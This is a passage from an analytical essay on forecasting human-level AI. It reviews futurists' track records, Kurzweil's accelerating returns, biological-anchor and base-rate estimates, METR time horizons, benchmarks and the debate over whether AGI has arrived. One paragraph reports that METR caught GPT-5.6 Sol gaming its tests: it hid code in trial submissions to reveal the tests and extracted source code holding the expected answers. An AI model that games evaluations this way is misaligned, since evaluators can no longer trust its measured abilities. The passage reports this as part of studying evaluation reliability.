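| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine", and some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents. But the scoring involved a lot of judgement. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. If we count Asimov's 14 ambiguous predictions as misses, his score falls from 44% to 35%.

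A hit rate depends on which predictions people choose to make, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a serious prediction about human-level AI has roughly a 45% chance of coming true. Anyone can score 100% by predicting that the world will still have telephones. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Few of the forecasters had said how confident they were, and there was rarely a simple method, such as extending a trend line, to compare the forecasts with.

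Many forecasts were also too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and it was about 10 parts per million too high. But it is unclear what would fulfill a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else.

These studies therefore don't give a probability for human-level AI, but they show that informed people who felt at least 80% sure of their predictions about technology three decades ahead were right about half as often as they expected.

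### Whether progress is accelerating

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil thinks that forecasts like Kahn and Wiener's are based on the wrong growth curve. His "law of accelerating returns", set out in a 2001 essay, holds that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress grows exponentially and the rate of growth itself rises. A single technology eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects another to take over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If he is right, a goal that would take thousands of years at that rate could be reached within the century.

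Part of Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life through language and printing to the computer, in which each gap is much shorter than the one before. Critics usually object that he chose the milestones himself. He responded by combining fifteen lists made by other people, and found the same pattern. But everyone who wrote those lists lived at about the same time, and people remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones.

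Suppose someone picks four milestones, from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history seems to be speeding up towards the present. A scholar in the year 1500 who picked events the same way would have found the same gaps and concluded that history was speeding up towards 1500. To show real acceleration, we need a quantity measured the same way throughout.

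Kurzweil does use such measurements for computing, where growth has been exponential for decades. Elsewhere his numbers are less reliable. In his 2001 essay he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Dan Luu, who has checked the track records of well-known futurists, gives the actual increase at the time as 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, and growth in life expectancy was tending to slow.

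Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the list behind that claim and got 7%. Karnofsky reports a larger assessment of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Those for 2009 were about evenly split between true and false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. If progress had accelerated as Kurzweil expected, his longer-range predictions probably would not have done so much worse.

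### More researchers for the same progress

Progress can continue at a steady rate and still become harder to produce. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That rate held for decades, but maintaining it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by this measure each researcher had become about one-eighteenth as productive. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as about 6.8% a year, so productivity halved roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries, products and firms.

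A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense as they were at the start. The next doubling has to add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it isn't surprising that it takes more people.

This is a reasonable objection to saying that ideas have become "harder" to find, but it doesn't help the pace argument, which usually relies on the doublings continuing. If the number of researchers has to grow 18-fold every four decades or so, the next four decades would bring it to 324 times the number in the early 1970s. Companies managed the first 18-fold increase by hiring from a growing population of graduates, and they can't do that indefinitely. Machines that did the research would remove this limit, but people use the pace argument partly to predict when we will have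 such machines.

The third premise, that science isn't slowing down, therefore needs a qualification. In chip-making, at least, the past pace depended on rapidly growing effort, so anyone who projects that pace forward also has to explain where the additional effort will come from.

### Whether new papers are less disruptive

A more direct challenge to the third premise came in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They used the CD index, which looks at who cites a paper in the five years after it appears. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. The index is

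(F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1 to 1. A paper with F = 10, B = 4 and R = 6 scores 6/20, or 0.3. As *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* explains, the assumption is that when people cite a paper and ignore what it was based on, it has made the older work irrelevant.

If a paper has no references, B and R are zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the 2023 study's charts, although its averages included them. When they removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank. They also checked the originals of 100 papers that another database listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have them.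 They argue that the 2023 study had mostly measured improvements in record-keeping.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the problem was the critics' database. A fifth of the entries they could match to a more detailed catalogue were not research, and the database included the children's book *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked, 48 were also in the database used for the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' correction to their own data, the index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, a drop they compare to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel prize-winner's.

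*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their claim. Their original title called data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline. The published title, as reported by their university in Brussels (VUB, 2026), says such errors "can partially drive" it.

The decline in the index is probably real, though smaller than it first appeared. Park and colleagues count nearly 100 studies that have found a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive? (2026)* lists many of them, including a study of 463,000 physics papers that used a measure designed to be robust to changes in the number of references per paper. The evidence on related measures is less consistent. The 2023 study also reported that papers were combining earlier work in less unusual ways, but *Generalization and the Rise of System-level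 Creativity in Science* (2025) found the opposite trend in a different database.

It's less clear that the decline matters for the pace argument. Average papers score 0.040 and Nobel-winning ones 0.131 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the index barely separates ordinary work from the best. The average can also fall because scientists publish many more routine papers, and the 2023 study found that the number of highly disruptive ones stayed about the same. Some young fields don't follow the trend, and Park and colleagues mention studies that found disruptiveness rising in AI. The index measures how scientists cite one another, so we can't infer from a change in it whether progress toward a particular machine is speeding up or slowing down.

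### A rate without a distance

Even a steady, well-measured rate of progress gives a date only if we know how far there is to go. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, biologists knew that the human genome had about 3 billion letters, and they could count how many they had read. They planned to finish in 15 years and announced completion in 2003, two years early. But about 8% of the genome was still missing, because it consisted largely of repeats that the methods of the time couldn't put in order. Researchers didn't publish a complete sequence until 2022.

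Fusion researchers also have a scale for measuring progress. They multiply the density of the hot fuel by its temperature and by how long it keeps its heat, and they know roughly what value a power station needs. In magnetic reactors this number rose about ten-thousandfold in the thirty years to the late 1990s, doubling about every 2.3 years. It still had to rise about sixfold, which would have taken another six years at the same rate. Nearly thirty years later, no magnetic reactor has reached the required value, mainly because the next step required a much larger and more expensive machine. A power station must also survive years of radiation and sell its electricity at a competitive price, which the scale doesn't measure.

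We can't measure how close we are to human-level AI. We can measure how fast chips improve or how quickly laboratories map neurons, but nobody knows how much of either would be enough, or whether the hardest part is something else. Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was software, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much of that people have already worked out.

Kurzweil's supporters can reply that exponential growth makes the distance to human-level AI matter less. If a technology doubles in power every two years, it improves a thousandfold in about 20 years and a millionfold in about 40. So misjudging the required improvement by a factor of a thousand changes the predicted date by only two decades. This is correct if human-level AI requires only more of the power that is doubling. If it also requires a new idea, more doublings may not bring anyone closer to finding it.

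In the seventeenth century John Wilkins, a founder of the Royal Society, proposed to reach the Moon in a vehicle with wings taken from high-flying birds. According to *Space in 150 years from fantasy through fiction to fact and function*, he thought the journey would be easy once the traveller was above the clouds. He wrote before Newton showed that the Earth's gravity extends to the Moon and beyond. Even if Wilkins had measured exactly how fast people were learning to fly, he would have had no idea when they would reach the Moon, because he didn't know about the main obstacle.

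## Estimating a date from base rates and from the brain's computing power

A forecaster who can't measure how far away human-level AI is can still estimate a date in two ways. One is to ask how often ambitious projects succeed in a given year. The other is to compare the computing a brain does while a person grows up with the computing engineers use to train a machine. Researchers at the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) worked out both methods in detail in 2020 and 2021.

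### Seventy years without success

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort went into the research each year and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson asks what chance of success this person should expect. His simplest version treats each year as a try with the same unknown chance of success.

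Suppose that in 1956 you would have given the first year a chance of 1 in 300. That is like having already seen 300 tries, one of which succeeded. After 70 more failures you have seen one success in 370 tries, so the chance for the next year is 1/370. If that year fails too, the chance for the year after is 1/371, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

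because everything in between cancels. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%. In general, if the first year's chance was *p* and *t* years have passed without success, the chance of success within *n* more years is

*n* / (*t* + *n* + 1/*p* − 1)

A first-year chance of 1/100 gives 5.6%, and 1/2 gives 12%. The first-year chance of 1/2 comes from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for someone who knows nothing about the chance of an event and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Laplace's rule is far too optimistic for AI. It implies that in 1956 there was an even chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. It also gives different answers for different units of time. With two-year tries, the chance for the first decade falls to 83%, and with one-month tries, it rises to 99%. Davidson avoids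 this by choosing a first-year chance that gives a sensible result over a longer period, such as a century.

The calculation also shows that seventy years of failure are weak evidence that AI is very far off. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. Someone who puts the chance for the next decade at one in a thousand must have another reason, such as having thought from the start that the problem would take thousands of years.

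### Choosing the inputs

Davidson chose the first-year chance by comparing AGI with other kinds of project. He thought the most relevant were ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list left out failures, he reduced the chance of success within a century to 25%, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300. He also considered famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 each year. The data for these are better, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building an intelligent machine. A third comparison, with technologies that transformed work and society, suggested a chance below 1/130, because he counted only two such transformations in history.

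He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and called all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak. The estimate for the next ten years varies by a factor of six across that range. It also depends on when the counting starts, as the table shows.

| Start of serious effort | *p* = 1/1000 | *p* = 1/300 | *p* = 1/100 | *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
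| 1956 | 0.9% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 2000 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 7.4% | 27% |

Work on human-level AI arguably began around 1650, when philosophers started trying to represent reasoning as a system of symbols, or around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. It could even have begun in 5000 BC, if all attempts to automate work count. The start date matters a great deal to someone who began as an optimist, but very little to someone who began with a chance of 1/1000. Because far less happened in an ancient year than in a modern one, Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, and the seven thousand years before 1956 then counted as only 139 to 220 modern ones.

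A calendar year is also a crude unit of effort, because it counts the same whether a hundred people or a hundred thousand are working on the problem. Davidson instead counted each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one try. He estimated that AI research was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. At those rates, a year contains about ten tries in AI and about four in a typical field. This change raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 4% to 8%. He also counted each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a try, which gave about 15%, partly because he allowed for a later start date. After combining these versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

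A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the result useless because there was no clear-cut "first trial" to assign a chance to. Davidson's formula does make 1956 the most likely year for success, which is absurd for a project that needs many separate advances. To test whether this matters, he assumed that AGI requires several independent achievements and kept the chance of success in the first century the same. The calendar-year estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The change is small because Davidson assumes only that at least one achievement is still missing. The chance would be much lower if we knew that fifty were missing, but he deliberately leaves out evidence about how near AGI is.

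Leaving out this evidence has odd results. At the end of 2020, the formula gave a 4.2% chance of success by the end of 2036, starting from 1/300. It now gives 2.6% for the same deadline, because six more years have passed without success and fewer years remain. AI systems improved enormously in those six years, but the calculation counts each year only as a failure. The formula also gives almost the same chance of success in the next ten years to a fusion power station, which engineers have been trying to build for 80 years. Davidson acknowledges that some people will think he has excluded the most important evidence, and he offers his figures as a starting point to adjust for it.

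### How much computing would match a brain

The brain offers a way to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asks how many operations a second would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the brain does. The number may be far lower than a detailed emulation of the brain needs, because a program can do the same tasks without copying what happens inside neurons.

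Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals that cross synapses. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average. That makes between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes between one and a hundred operations, the total is between 10¹³ and roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

He compared this with estimates from other methods, including one that scales up from a part of the nervous system whose work machines can already do. In 1998 Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, with about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which suggests 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this kind of estimate less weight because the rest of the brain may work quite differently from the retina.

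Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations a second than that. Carlsmith didn't consider this reasoning conclusive, but he thought that matching the brain was unlikely to take more.

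He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would be enough, and a more efficient program might need much less. He also assumed adequate memory and the right software, "which may be very hard to create". In 2020 a processor with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $10,000, so ten of them would have supplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000, but the software did not exist.

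### From a lifetime to all of evolution

In machine learning, engineers produce the program by training it, which means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training takes far more computation than running the finished program. According to Carlsmith, one program that classifies photographs needs about 10¹⁰ operations for each picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹. The natural comparison for training is therefore a brain that is still learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a total between 10²² and 10²⁶.

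This lifetime figure is the lowest starting point that Cotra (2020) considers in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. "TAI" means transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* says that such an AI would probably have to be about as smart as a person. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train one with 2020 methods.

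The lifetime figure assumes that engineers' learning methods are as efficient as a child's brain. Cotra doubted this, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and she raised her estimate to about 10²⁸ FLOP. At the other extreme, engineers might have to repeat all the evolution that produced the brain. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a roundworm, and estimated that all nervous systems since the first neurons had performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Over a billion years, that is about 3,000 operations a second for each animal, which is reasonable for a worm with some 5,000 synapses that are each active about once a second.

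Cotra gave most weight to estimates that use the brain only to set the size of the machine. She assumed a neural network that runs at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Larger networks need more examples, and she estimated how many more from the record of existing networks. The computation for training is then

*F* × *H* × *K* × *P*⁰·⁸

where *F* is the number of operations per second of experience, *H* is the length of each example in seconds, *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* is a constant of about 1,700.

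The length *H*, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is how long the system must run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Her example is a system that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes 3 × 10⁹ parameters, 10¹¹ operations a second and a horizon of one hour, since that is roughly how long it takes to see whether one player learns faster than another. Training then requires about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ hour-long examples and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. With a horizon of one second, training would take 3,600 times less computation and cost about $65,000.

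Cotra considered the horizon her greatest source of uncertainty. To replace a person in any job, an AI must learn new skills on its own. Natural selection improved this ability in animals over generations that lasted months or years, so engineers may need horizons that long. But they may find shortcuts. They can reward a machine for steps that usually lead to good results, as a teacher praises a child for doing homework long before anyone knows what career it will lead to. A machine can also learn a long task by practising the short steps that make it up.

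Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises Cotra's six estimates and the probability she gave to each. The last two columns are calculations of how long it would take to reach each figure from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of a large training run in 2025. In the first, the largest training run grows fivefold a year. In the second, it grows 1.87-fold a year, the rate that follows from her assumptions that after 2025 spending would double every two years and the price of computing would halve every two and a half.

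| Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Weight | Years at fivefold growth | Years at 1.87-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2 | 5 |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% | 8 | 20 |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 9 | 23 |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 11 | 29 |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% | 15 | 38 |
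| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 20 | 53 |

The weights add up to 90%, because Cotra kept 10% for the possibility that every estimate was much too low.

### How far training runs have come

Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a third of the unadjusted lifetime figure. Training Google's PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 times the lifetime figure. Epoch AI, which tracks the computation used to train notable models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, or about 500 times the lifetime figure. It also estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, although the increase from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was closer to fourfold a year.

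Passing 10²⁴ in 2022 did not produce human-level AI. This counts against the simplest version of the method, in which a machine needs only as much computation as a growing brain. Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁸ remains possible, since it is still 20 times the estimate for Grok 4.

If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach the evolution figure about 20 years after Grok 4, in the mid-2040s. But that growth can't last 20 years unless computing gets cheaper much faster than Cotra expected. If the largest run now costs $500 million and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, spending on the largest run would have to rise almost fourfold a year. It would pass Cotra's ceiling of 1% of America's national income in about five years, and in ten years it would be more than twice the world's output. At that ceiling, the largest run would use about 10³⁰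 FLOP, a hundredth of the lowest neural-network estimate.

The table also shows how much the growth rate matters. The estimates from 10³² to 10³⁷ span a factor of 100,000. At fivefold annual growth, covering that range would take seven years, but if spending stopped growing and only prices fell, it would take more than forty.

Better algorithms could make up some of the shortfall. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis in which the computation needed for a given score on the ImageNet photographs fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 15 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with the requirement halving every two to three years. That would reduce the 10³² estimate to about 6 × 10³⁰ by 2030, still more than the spending ceiling would cover, while the ImageNet rate would reduce it to about 4 × 10²⁹, which would be affordable. However, the ImageNet rate comes from a single task, and progress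 on a broader set of abilities could be faster or slower.

### Whether brains and computers use computation alike

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that the brain also uses about 20 watts of power, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

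There is good evidence that brains and computers use computation differently. A person takes minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, even though their brain is doing the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A computer can do the multiplication in a few operations. But people have often needed much less training data to learn. According to Cotra, GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, but in 2020 it was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while professional players generally train for a few years.

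Cotra can reply that she allowed for this by giving the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5% and basing the neural-network estimates on how much data real networks need. That is a strong reply to the charge that she simply equated a brain with a computer, but the brain still determines the size of the network in those estimates. If a network a tenth of that size were enough, it would need a tenth of the operations per second and about a sixth of the examples, so about 63 times less computation.

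Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra, argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that if AI models keep growing and becoming more efficient at the rates she estimated, even some of her most extreme requirements will probably become affordable this century. On this view, her estimates are more useful for setting rough limits than for picking a year. Epoch AI similarly treats the date when training one huge model becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound" for transformative AI, because that approach is unusually brute-force and someone may find a cheaper way first.

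This is a better reply to Yudkowsky, because an upper bound doesn't require brains and computers to work alike. But it does require that enough computation would produce the intelligence, and even the evolution figure doesn't guarantee that. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Engineers who repeated evolution on a computer would have to simulate the food, predators and weather that real animals already had, in enough detail for intelligence to be useful. Human intelligence may also have been a lucky result that a second run of the same length would not produce.

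Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's median date of 2050 was thirty years away when she wrote, which is about how far off AI forecasters have often placed human-level AI. That is a reason to examine her choice of weights closely, but it doesn't show a mistake in them.

### How the forecast has changed

According to Epoch AI, Cotra's 2020 model gave transformative AI a chance of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives Cotra's original estimate for 2036 as about 15%. By then she had moved her own median from 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think short horizons might be enough. She had changed her mind about how machines learn, which the biological figures don't settle, while the estimate of the brain's computing power had stayed the same.

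The writer Scott Alexander revisited her report in Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits it with predicting the AI boom and getting the "scaling hypothesis" right, meaning that training larger models on more data would keep making them more capable. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues against his partial defence.

Alexander praises the claim that computation drives progress in AI, which has held up well since 2020. A forecaster could accept that claim without any figure from biology, by following how ability improves as training runs grow. To estimate a date, the forecaster would still need to know how much computation is enough, and the success of larger models doesn't show whether that is 10²⁸, 10³⁴ or some figure unrelated to brains.

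Davidson's estimate of 8% by 2036 is within a factor of two of Cotra's 15%, but it isn't an independent check on her forecast, because part of it relies on her projections of computing prices and spending and on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Davidson's calendar-year version doesn't depend on their work, and it gives only 4% by 2036.

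## Current AI systems and current forecasts

Davidson's calculation leaves out how capable AI systems have become, and Cotra's can't show how much computation is enough. Tests of current systems help with both problems. They are also evidence on whether human-level AI is possible, because they show what a machine can do without copying a brain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are among the strongest systems in late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

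### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon might do the work in five minutes, because the horizon is based on how long people take, not on the model's speed.

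GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, an increase of about eight doublings in three years. METR could give only a lower limit because its suite had few tasks longer than 16 hours, and it called any measurement above that unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task, the test can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same model's horizon as four hours at an 80% success rate.

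The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the task times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

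Some doublings can be harder than others even if the doubling time is steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

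Models have also begun to cheat on tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

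*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's results from a broader set of tasks. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

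### An index, a set of puzzles and some office work

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI). A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so we can compare models tested on different benchmarks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. According to Naam, five points have corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to what METR found.

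The index tracks the pace of progress well, but its scale doesn't show where an average person would score. A single number also doesn't show differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

ARC-AGI-3 does allow a comparison with people. It consists of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored under 1%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With a harness that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory, it scored 99.9%.

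The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies' models. The higher score is still relevant here because human-level AI could be a model together with its software, provided the software isn't tailored to one test. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the foundation's own warning that even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. Unlike most of life, the games are closed worlds where the same action always has the same effect.

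Models do less well on ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On the benchmark in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers chip design, law, finance and similar work, the best model scored 12%.

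These results show that the models can't yet replace specialists, but not that the models are below the level of an average person, who can't design a chip and would probably also fail Epoch's standard.

### Whether machines have already reached human level

Some people think the wait is over. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for their university, summarises the argument. We credit other people with general intelligence on the evidence of what they say and do, without requiring them to be perfect or to master every subject. The evidence comes in three tiers:

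1. Ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
2. Expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and his colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that hardly any people reach the third. They point out that people also have false memories, in response to the complaint that models make things up.

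The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his co-authors Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which test scores don't establish. They also object that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In one experiment, models often gave news sources the same ratings as people, but stayed confident where the evidence was thin and people withheld judgment. They add that the models lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up and check their work.

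Their point about overconfidence concerns something people do better, so it is directly relevant to whether models perform at human level. The general point about processes is relevant only if a different process leads to worse results somewhere. Their doubts about long tasks and unfamiliar problems were stronger in early 2026 than after the ARC-AGI-3 results.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues instead that we know language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent. He would accept that a machine was intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did. By that test, people might not count as intelligent either if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain. The objection also leaves open whether the models can do what a person does, because it concerns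 how we should describe what is going on inside them.

*Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen's argument shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though they were the same. It objects more to the question than to the answer.

Executives have made similar claims using very different standards. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the first AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had been achieved, but R&D World explains that he meant a program that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such programs building a company like Nvidia at zero. The business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

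Mollick's phrase describes the evidence best. The strongest models do far better than an average person on exam questions, programming and mathematics. If great strengths can make up for serious weaknesses, Chen and his colleagues have a good case that these models are human-level. But *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match an average person at each main kind of intellectual ability, and nobody has shown that any system does.

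### Whether the tests can be trusted

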